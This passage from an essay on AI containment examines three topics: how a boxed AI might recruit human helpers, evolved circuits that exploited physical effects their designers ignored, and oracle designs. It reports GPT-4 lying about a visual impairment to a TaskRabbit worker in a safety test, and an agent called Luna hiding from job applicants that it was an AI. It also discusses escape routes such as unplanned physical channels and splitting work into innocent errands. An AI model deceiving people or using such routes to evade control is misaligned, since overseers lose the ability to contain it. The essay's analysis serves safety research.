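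## People who act for an AI

An AI with no robots can still get physical work done if a person does it. A person can also open a bank account, sign a lease or show a passport. One willing helper could supply much of what a program on a server lacks, so nearly every version of the argument includes recruitment. In the 2008 protein story, the AI needs someone to mix the proteins, and Karnofsky's AIs need allies to own property for them on paper.

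Proponents name ordinary ways an AI could get people to act for it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists paying, blackmailing, tricking, "or even just asking users for help". It compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

Those bosses did not have to leave their cells. An AI might likewise stay in its box and persuade somebody to do things for it outside, instead of persuading a guard to let it out. This kind of help is probably easier to get, because the helper need not knowingly break a rule. But the best-known attempt to test recruitment was about persuading a guard to open the box.

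### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who said they would refuse to release a boxed AI, whatever it told them. In 2002 he began testing this claim in text-chat role-plays, in which he played the AI and the other person played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. If the gatekeeper still refused after at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum. He played against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let the AI out.

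The two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had already followed those for the AI's player. Under these rules, the gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse to free the AI for any reason or none. The AI's player may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, because the gatekeeper has to free it knowingly and voluntarily.

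Some of these rules make the task harder than it would be for a real AI. The AI's player does not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine, though a real AI might need nothing more. Other rules make the task easier. The AI's player decides the result of any test inside the game, so if he says he has handed over a cure for cancer, the cure works. The gatekeeper can't consult real colleagues, and if she asks for a week to think, the AI's player can announce that a week has passed. A laboratory that took boxing seriously would presumably let its staff check claims and talk to one another.

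In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three later games he played for much higher stakes, after people started offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first of these games and lost the next two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

He therefore won three games out of five. Even if these had been independent trials on typical people, that result would be consistent with any true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. The players were not typical, because they had approached him and his stated policy was to accept only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. He thought the later players were merely curious. He won both games for small sums and only one of the three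 for large sums, which might suggest that gatekeepers hold out better when they have more to lose, but five games are too few to show this.

The players also agreed never to reveal what they had said unless both consented. Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who read a winning conversation could claim that the argument would not have worked on them. This is a fair point about hindsight, but the secrecy keeps outsiders from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper might have met an argument he couldn't answer, or he might have privately decided that news of an escape would make people take the danger seriously, a motive that would not help a real AI. Yudkowsky has revealed only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

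Other people have played since. Justin Corwin ran 26 games with no time limit and chose the players himself, which avoids the problem of self-selected volunteers. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* reports that he and Yudkowsky won many of their games but not all. Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Another player describes losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. These reports can't establish a success rate either, since games in which the gatekeeper simply keeps refusing give players less to write about.

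The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* objects that prison guards rarely release anyone voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than they are. It also questions whether Yudkowsky could talk a real guard into freeing him within a few hours. The comparison exposes a weakness in the AI-box game, in which the gatekeeper is both able and allowed to release the AI. A prison guard is not allowed to release prisoners and would go to prison for doing so. But a prisoner usually has nothing that the prison wants, whereas a laboratory builds a boxed AI in the hope of getting something from it.

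If the results were reported honestly, the games show that a person who has firmly resolved to refuse can still give in. They don't measure how often a superintelligence would succeed, and each game tested only one gatekeeper. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI would have to convince a committee, but said he didn't have time to play it.

### A hired worker in 2023

The first famous case of an AI misleading a hired helper came from a safety test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs.

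The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and invent an excuse. It then told the worker it had a visual impairment. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the worker solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 needed a researcher's assistance to seek this help because it couldn't browse the web. The researcher carried out its actions on the site and gave it hints. Current agents can use websites themselves. OpenAI also reported that in these early tests GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. The published account describes one exchange and gives no success rate. It mainly shows that a model could produce a plausible lie when a helper asked an awkward question, and that the lie was enough to get help with a small, apparently harmless job.

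### Help that nobody asked for

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a popular ChatGPT model, with GPT-5. Many users protested and demanded the old model back, which surprised some OpenAI researchers, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

In this case people volunteered their help. GPT-4o had flattered its users, but the supplement stresses that it wasn't trying to raise "an army of loyal supporters". Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine what a smart AI could do if it tried. The episode is relevant to containment because the last safeguard of most boxes is the owners' ability to switch the machine off, and here customers got OpenAI to partly reverse a shutdown. But the protesters were asking for a product they liked, and they gave up and risked almost nothing by doing so. Their success was also temporary, because OpenAI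 retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives two examples of AI systems bringing groups of people together. In one, AI agents in a public experiment called AI Village planned an interactive storytelling event, held in San Francisco in June 2025, and invited the public. About two dozen people came. The agents looked for an audience, but the people running the experiment had given them the task.

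In the other example, hundreds of people turned up in Dublin in October 2024 for a Halloween parade that did not exist, after a website advertised it. People ran the site and used AI to help write its pages, but no AI was trying to gather a crowd. The incident shows that people will act on false information without checking it, as they did before AI. Neither crowd did any work or risked more than a wasted evening.

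### A market for hired hands

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder, Patricia Tani, launched the website RentAHuman in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Workers list their skills and prices or apply for advertised tasks, and receive cryptocurrency when they finish, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, suggests sending someone to inspect a shopfront, collect a package or document an event. In December 2026 it advertised more than 787,000 profiles. The number has barely grown since the summer, when JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cited the platform's figure of 776,000 sign-ups.

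The site has far more workers than jobs. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to earn money there for two days in its first weeks and made nothing. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Requesters had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker. One of the researchers applied for a small task, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

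It is hard to tell how many of the employers are AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, and that some accounts posted them less than a minute apart. But a person can also use those channels, and an agent can use the ordinary website. By 31 May, the public labels gave a much lower figure. Of the 779 listings YeckehZaare (2026) examined in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, 676 were labelled "human" and 72 named an agent or bot. Those 72 came from 20 displayed names.

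The two counts measure different things, so they don't show that agents left the site between February and May. The labels are also unreliable. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 that had come through the software channels. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

Journalists have confirmed a few completed jobs. In October, an artist named Peter Weiler tried out the site by hiring someone for $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Pérez Colomé could find no explanation for that job, so it is unclear whether a person or an AI ordered it.

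Some listings look more like an agent's own request. One software account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with a description that included "I need a body", and 31 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a human wrote the listing. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, lists live uses such as data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat that an AI manages. This information comes from the company, which has good reason to emphasise such uses.

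Demand for markets where AI agents hire people seems small so far. YeckehZaare looked for rival markets and found that one had a single listing and another had none. RentAHuman makes one route to harm easier, because an agent can now ask for a stranger's help with a few lines of code. But people could already hire strangers online in 2008, when Yudkowsky published his story.

### Shops that agents manage

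Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses as experiments, has provided better evidence that agents can hire people. It opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by telephone and paid them afterwards, according to the trade publication blooloop. Luna also hired a contractor to put up shelves and two full-time employees to run the shop.

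Luna sought these helpers itself, but only because the company had given it a shop to staff. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson claims that the businesses have no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Yet Andon is the legal employer of the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) revealed Luna's first dismissal of an employee, who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

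The shop is the closest of these cases to the recruitment that proponents describe. An agent found strangers, told them what to do and got real work from them over months. It did so openly, for a lawful purpose, and with its owner's money and legal standing. An AI recruiting against its owner's wishes would have to find substitutes for that money and legal standing, and people willing to work without the owner's backing.

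### Changing minds and recruiting helpers

Researchers have measured AI's ability to persuade people much more carefully than its ability to recruit them. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues published a trial in *Nature Human Behaviour* with 900 people in the United States. Each participant debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, participants had 81 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position than in ordinary debates between people. Without the facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human.

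Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a far larger study, which *Science* published in December 2025. They tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

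These are large effects for political persuasion, but a participant who moves 16 points only marks a different place on a scale, and nobody asks her to act on it. Someone who knowingly helps an AI do harm has to spend time, risk prison and keep going when doubts arise later. The average also doesn't show how the change is spread across participants. A recruiter gains much more if a few people become devoted and the rest don't move at all than if everyone becomes slightly more sympathetic.

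An AI that can approach many people needs only a few to agree. If it approached a million people and one in 10,000 would knowingly help with something harmful, it would find 100 helpers. But if one in 100 of the people it approached reported it, there would also be about 10,000 reports. To recruit secretly, the AI would have to predict who would agree before asking them, which the trials did not test. If an AI is allowed to talk only to Alice, and she is a typical person, its chance of recruiting her on these figures is one in 10,000.

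A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than the models in these trials, but the trials can't show by how much. Being better at changing people's political opinions also might not make it better at persuading them to do things that put them at risk.

### Helpers who talk, and helpers who don't know

Critics of the recruitment route say that helpers compare notes, complain about their employer and go to the police when a job seems wrong. Andon's café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages, is a mild example. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays the company's report that the baristas then put Mona's strangest orders on a shelf where customers could see them. The staff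 questioned the orders and made the mistakes public even though they had no reason to suspect anything worse than incompetence.

The record of such cases is biased in the critics' favour, though, because it leaves out cases where someone did an odd job for an AI and nobody reported it.

Another objection is that an AI would need an identity to pay people. Banks check their customers, and an employer has to exist in law. Cryptocurrency weakens this objection because its owner can be hard to trace, but the AI still has to get the money. In the known cases, people provided it. JURIST notes that an agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or a developer, and Andon Labs paid for its shop. The AIs Karnofsky describes would earn their own money, which would be much harder for a boxed AI.

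Identity checks may also apply to the wrong party. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of the listings on RentAHuman asked workers to prove who they were, while nobody could verify from the public data whether the requester was a person. A rule that made requesters identify themselves and say who was responsible for an agent could help control hiring through large platforms, but it would not cover a helper whom the AI met in an ordinary conversation.

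Proponents answer both objections by arguing that a helper may see only a harmless piece of the plan. An AI would not need to recruit a criminal if it could divide the work into innocent errands for several honest people. The helper in Yudkowsky's protein story sees only such a piece, as did the TaskRabbit worker, who thought he was helping somebody with poor eyesight. If proponents are right, the role-plays and persuasion trials tested a harder task than an AI would need to accomplish, because people can accept an innocent errand without changing their minds.

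The evidence supports the reply's first step. The person in Porto walked in circles for €9 without learning why. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task but not its purpose. They also describe an automated system with at least seven listings that asked workers to phone an organisation and send the answers to a computer. RetailWire reports that Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, saying that the information would put off good candidates. People evidently do small jobs for strangers without asking much, and some agents already leave out facts that might make them ask.

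There is much less evidence that many harmless errands can add up to something large. None of the documented jobs was part of such a project. Whoever plans one has to make the errands fit together, notice when somebody does one badly and find a replacement. Current agents struggle with far simpler coordination. When about 25 *Fortune* journalists sent requests to an Andon agent called Vendo before a conference, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't, according to Lichtenberg. A superintelligence would keep better records, but it would still depend on strangers to turn up.

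The AI would also need to check what the strangers had done. Because it couldn't visit the site, it would have to ask for photographs, receipts or a written report. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 per cent of listings asked for a photograph and 58 per cent for written confirmation. Each request might make the helper wonder what the job is for, and it leaves a record that an investigator could use later. But the records would be scattered and each would look innocent, so they would help to stop the plan only if someone had a reason to put them together before it was finished.

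Some harmful plans may need only one or two errands. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. But if the project needs hundreds of experiments, the assistants would have to work for a long time on something they didn't understand, which makes the objection that people ask questions much stronger. The reply that a plan can be split into harmless pieces therefore works best for plans that need little new technology or have already reached their last step.

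An AI in a strict box can't recruit anonymous strangers. Without internet access, it can't post a listing or pretend to be a customer with poor eyesight, and everyone it talks to knows that it is an AI. Its only possible helpers are the laboratory's staff, who have been warned about it. Like Alice, they are also the people most likely to carry out its instructions. If the laboratory divides those instructions among many employees for security, each of them will see only a harmless piece. It would be safer for several people to read all the instructions and have the authority to stop the work.

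## Evolved circuits that used effects their designers ignored

A box's designers can list its staff, suppliers and robots, but the box is also a physical object, and it may have channels that nobody planned. The usual evidence for this comes from experiments in the 1990s and early 2000s, in which a simple program designed electronic circuits by trial and error. The program had no built-in knowledge of electronics, but some of its circuits depended on physical effects that the experimenters had ignored.

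### Trial and error on a real chip

The method needs hardware that software can rewire, such as a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of small cells. A string of bits in the chip's memory sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from, so loading a new string creates a new circuit.

The program uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with a set of random strings, loads each one onto the chip, and scores how well the resulting circuit does the task. It then makes a new set, mostly by combining parts of high-scoring strings and changing a few bits at random, and tests those.

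Designers can also run the search on a simulated chip, but then a circuit can benefit only from effects that somebody wrote into the simulation. On a real chip, the search keeps whatever raises the score, even if nobody knows why it works.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the first search of this kind on an FPGA in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The task is easy with a clock, or with external parts that charge at a known rate. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought this would make the task impossible.

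The cells are far too fast for the job. A signal passes through one in less than 5 nanoseconds, while a cycle lasts 0.1 milliseconds for one tone and 1 millisecond for the other. If passing through a cell took one second, the circuit would have to distinguish a cycle of about five and a half hours from one of more than two days.

The search could use only 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, a ten-by-ten block in one corner. Describing their settings took 1,800 bits, so the number of possible combinations has 542 digits. The search tested about 250,000 candidates, 50 in each of 5,000 generations. In each test, the circuit received ten short tones in random order over about five seconds. Its score depended on how much its average output voltage differed between the two kinds of tone. The run took two to three weeks.

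None of the 50 random starting circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. Around generation 2,550, the best circuit's output had a shape that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson then fixed the outputs of more and more cells at constant values, as long as the circuit kept working. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and according to the circuit diagram, some of those had no signal path through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of these cells made the circuit much worse, although its own output was not connected to anything and it only passed along signals from other cells. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells influenced their neighbours through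 the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the span of about 10 degrees Celsius to which the chip was exposed during the search. But when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 degrees by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker.

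He also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance.

Later accounts sometimes make the circuit sound more delicate than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes it as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson found that it worked across a range of temperatures and got gradually worse outside that range. Even without the exaggeration, the finding about the unconnected cells shows directly that the circuit used something the diagram left out.

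### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it at a controlled rate. Layzell left capacitors out, partly because Thompson's circuit had apparently kept time using stray electrical properties of the chip.

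The search could use ten transistors, plugged into a board that Layzell had designed. Software could connect them in different ways by setting the board's switches. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, puts the number of switches at about 1,500. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without being oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. These circuits had apparently amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and they led to an open switch whose very high electrical resistance made the circuit sensitive to faint signals. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage also rose when somebody's hand came near.

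The scoring rule explains why this paid. For frequencies above 60 Hz, it was:

score = *a* + *k* × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency in hertz, and *k* is a constant. The lowest and highest frequencies come from 20 readings taken over 2 milliseconds. A circuit with output at or below 60 Hz was scored only on strength, so that mains hum would not be counted as a slow oscillation.

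Layzell included the first term because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so early trials that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to improve. Rewarding any output, even noise, solved that problem but also rewarded amplifiers. In a room full of computers, an amplifier could pick up their radio signals. The rule measured only the output, not its source, so the second term also rewarded any of those signals that stayed steady for 2 milliseconds. A radio signal that averaged 24 kHz, with its lowest reading 5 per cent below its highest, would score 91 per cent of what a perfect oscillator scored on the second term.

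The radio circuits scored well on an automatic test, but people saw that something was wrong as soon as they looked at the output. Popular versions of the story leave out how poor the signal was. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, a magazine essay about the danger from AI, claims that the circuit produced a reliable wave that was hard to tell from an ordinary oscillator's. In that version, the circuit's makers were fooled until they took it apart.

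### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

Bird and Layzell also found circuits that relied on objects around them. In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was attached, because it gave them a path to 0 volts.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The laboratory had good power supplies and filters on the mains, but the circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances that got through. If the researchers reloaded the same circuit, it worked whether the iron was on or off. But it failed if they set the board's switches in a different order, perhaps because the original order left some charge in a particular place.

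Nobody could fully explain how the successful oscillators worked. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. The researchers also simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated versions did not oscillate.

They had more success with the oscilloscope. When they represented it as an electrical resistance, the simulation reproduced the working circuit. So a model can include an unexpected effect once somebody knows about it. But the oscillator simulation was still missing something, even though its makers had tried to include the stray effects they could think of.

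### Why a model of the box is not the box

These experiments matter for containment by design because engineers assess a box using a diagram, a list of connections and a set of rules about what the software can do. A proof that the AI can't get past the barriers in this description doesn't cover any channel the description leaves out. Thompson's diagram left out a link between neighbouring cells, and Bird and Layzell had not thought of their circuit board as an aerial.

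Bird and Layzell also point out that a simulated circuit can't develop a sensor for an outside influence its programmer left out, because the programmer has to decide in advance which influences can affect which parts. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sensor. The British researcher Gordon Pask demonstrated it in 1958. He passed electric current through a dish of iron solution, where metal threads grew and dissolved. By supplying more current when the threads responded as he wanted, he trained them in about half a day to tell a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one.

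The search in all these experiments was much less intelligent than an engineer, so proponents argue that a superintelligence, which would understand physics, should find even more that its designers had missed. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Finds A Way* that once a system that pursues a score is connected to the real world, anything that affects the score can become part of its environment, including wiring, stray signals and people.

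AI systems have also exploited unintended effects in software. In a 2020 experiment, AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The simulator let a player push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls so that the seekers couldn't use them. The code of a software box may likewise permit more than its designers intended.

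Dharna and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a system will reach outside its sandbox whenever doing so can achieve its goal. Half of Bird and Layzell's runs produced real oscillators, although the same radio signals were presumably available. The search keeps good solutions that it happens to find, and it may never find one that crosses a boundary. How We Get To Next goes even further, claiming on the basis of the radio that attempts to contain very intelligent machines must fail. The radio is good evidence that a list of channels can be incomplete, but it doesn't show that every box has a usable channel missing from the list.

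### What the search had that a boxed AI might lack

The search could rewire its hardware directly, whereas a program on an ordinary computer can choose which calculations to run but usually can't change how the processor's parts connect. Even researchers lost this control for years. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that the maker of Thompson's chip discontinued it and FPGA manufacturers stopped publishing the format of the strings that configure their chips. Work like Thompson's largely stopped until outsiders decoded the format for another family of chips.

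Ordinary digital design also prevents most of the effects that the search exploited. Engineers divide a chip into parts and restrict how the parts can influence one another. A clock normally makes each part wait until its neighbours' voltages have settled at a value that counts as 0 or 1, so small differences in temperature or manufacture don't change the answer. Thompson had removed these restrictions to see what the search would do without them.

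But digital design mainly protects a computation from its surroundings and doesn't stop the computation from affecting them. The ordinary PCs in Bird and Layzell's laboratory still gave off radio waves that a nearby circuit could amplify. To prevent that kind of effect, the designers of a box need another barrier, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The enclosure would work even against radio effects that nobody had listed, but not against other kinds of effects.

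A more serious limit is that the search relied on feedback, receiving a score after every trial that rose with small improvements. Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. An AI that learned only whether it had escaped would similarly be unable to tell a nearly successful attempt from a hopeless one. It would do better if it could observe partial effects, so what a boxed AI can measure about its hardware and surroundings matters a great deal.

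A superintelligence might need fewer trials because it could reason about the physics, but Thompson gives a reason to doubt that reasoning would be enough. Designing his circuit on paper would require equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. The values in those equations also differ between chips. When Whitley and colleagues loaded the same simple oscillator onto four chips of the same model, its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of about 6 per cent. No textbook contains the exact values for a particular chip, so an AI would have to measure them, as it probably would for nanotechnology.

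The circuits were also fragile. Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. On two of them it produced nothing, and on the third it ran at a very different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 degrees, the frequency rose greatly and then the output dropped to zero, but the circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

Fragility is a big problem for a manufacturer, who needs a design to work in millions of products. It would matter less to a boxed AI, whose method would need to work on only one machine, and perhaps only once. Robust circuits may also be possible. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He thought this had a good chance of success.

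The radio received a signal and the other circuits drew on nearby equipment, so in every case the unexpected influence ran from the surroundings into the circuit. None of the circuits sent a message to anybody. To get out, a boxed AI would have to influence its surroundings, and something there would have to respond. Arbital's hypothetical AI, which reaches the internet by imitating a mobile phone signal, would need a phone network to accept that signal. The experiments don't test that step, so they are much better evidence that designers overlook channels than that an AI could use one to reach the world.

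Most of the surprises also came from one research group at one university, but other researchers have since repeated parts of the work. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), researchers evolved a new tone discriminator on a modern chip, testing circuits at more than 130 times the speed of earlier attempts. *Evolution in Materio* describes a tone discriminator evolved in a physical material instead of on an FPGA, although some attempts failed.

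### AI-designed hardware in 2025 and 2026

AI now designs chips that people find hard to understand, but that is different from a circuit using effects its designers ignored. Researchers at Princeton University developed a system that generates a radio chip's layout from the performance they want. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports that some of the results match or beat conventional designs. The lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, said the layouts look randomly shaped and that people can't really understand them, as Joe Wilkins reported for Futurism. At the University of Southern California, an algorithm has designed radio amplifiers with a power efficiency above 30 per cent, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026).

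These designs are surprising because they are unfamiliar yet perform well, whereas the evolved radio was surprising because it used something outside the design. An engineer may be unable to say why a strange layout works even when a standard physical model correctly predicts that it will. Such chips are still relevant to anyone reviewing an AI's inventions. Reviewers could test a chip they didn't understand, but the test would cover only what somebody thought to measure. Bird and Layzell's scoring rule measured 2 milliseconds of output and did not detect that the circuit was acting as a radio.

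Other recent work is done entirely in software. *GoalEvolve* (2026) improves the algorithms that lay out chips and scores the results on eight designs, using a model of a manufacturing process. A stray radio signal can't raise a score, because there is no physical chip to receive it. A search of this kind could still exploit an error in the model, but the result would probably be a chip that performed worse in reality than in the model.

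The closest recent successor to Thompson's method is *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), which evolved unclocked circuits on a cheap FPGA board in hours to days to improve performance on set tasks. Such searches are uncommon partly because of the computing they require. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) points out that an evolutionary search has to be repeated in full for every new circuit, and that even moderately sized designs need a lot of computing.

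No newer example seems as clear as the radio. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour for their 2026 paper, and they still used Bird and Layzell's experiment for electronic hardware. A newer example would probably need an AI that tests its designs on physical equipment and is allowed to use anything that raises the score. GPT-5's work with Ginkgo's robots was closer to this than most chip design is, because the score came from real mixtures in a laboratory.

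## Designs for an AI that only answers questions

An oracle AI is a boxed AI whose only open channel carries its answers. To build one, designers would have to close every accidental channel, including physical ones like those the evolved circuits used. An oracle is the strictest serious proposal for containment by design, because a box that let out any less would be useless.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered physical, informational and motivational limits on an AI that only answers questions. Physical limits isolate the machine from anything it could move or connect to. Informational limits restrict what it can learn and what its answers may contain. Motivational limits give it goals that it can satisfy just by answering.

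All these limits have weaknesses. A physically isolated oracle can still cause harm through its answers. Restricting its information makes it less useful, since an AI that knows no medicine can't suggest a cure. Good motives would make the other limits almost unnecessary, but nobody knows how to guarantee good motives, and even an AI whose only goal is to answer correctly has a reason to seek more computing power.

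The three concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. It is safer because people must choose to carry out its suggestions, but like Alice, they may not understand what they are carrying out.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs meant to address this. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it. If it values release above everything else, it will give that answer. They also assume that the box has no other flaws.

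The first design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for escaping. In a small, random share of cases, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It therefore gains nothing by persuading a reader to open the box, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer.

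The usual scoring rule for a numerical answer is

reward = −(*F* − *o*)² if nobody reads the answer, and 0 otherwise,

where *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. On average, the first line equals minus the variance of *F*, minus the squared distance between *o* and the expected value of *F*. An unread answer can't affect *F*, so the oracle does best by giving the value it would expect if nobody read its answer.

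A town might ask such an oracle how likely its dam is to fail this winter and get the answer 30 per cent. That figure is the oracle's estimate for a winter in which the town receives no answer. If the town then repairs the dam, the real risk falls below 30 per cent, but the town has still learned what it needed to know.

This safety measure has two drawbacks for the town. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, about one serious warning in a hundred goes unread. The town can't fix this by asking a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle also can't easily advise the town on how to repair the dam. Someone has to try a repair plan to score it, but nobody has seen the plans in the hidden cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work produces a useful answer only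 if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden.

They also ran a small experiment in which a neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the predicted amount. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody saw its predictions.

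Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world", because whoever asks the question intends to read the answer. For the company above, a public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. But an oracle searching for predictions that will come true may find several. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. If 10 per cent and 90 per cent would each become correct once announced, the oracle determines the start-up's chances by choosing which to announce.

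Heitzig solves this by having the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. The rule starts with what would happen if the oracle gave no answer. It then adds whatever would happen if people acted on an answer already in the range, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add. For the company, the range is 6 to 10.5. The oracle can no longer choose its answer, but the answer is less precise, and the rule depends on the oracle estimating people's reactions honestly.

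### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers people wrote in advance. In the strictest version, the list is just "yes" and "no". The oracle knows people will read its answer, and it may want to get out, but its designers have tried to leave out any answer that would release it.

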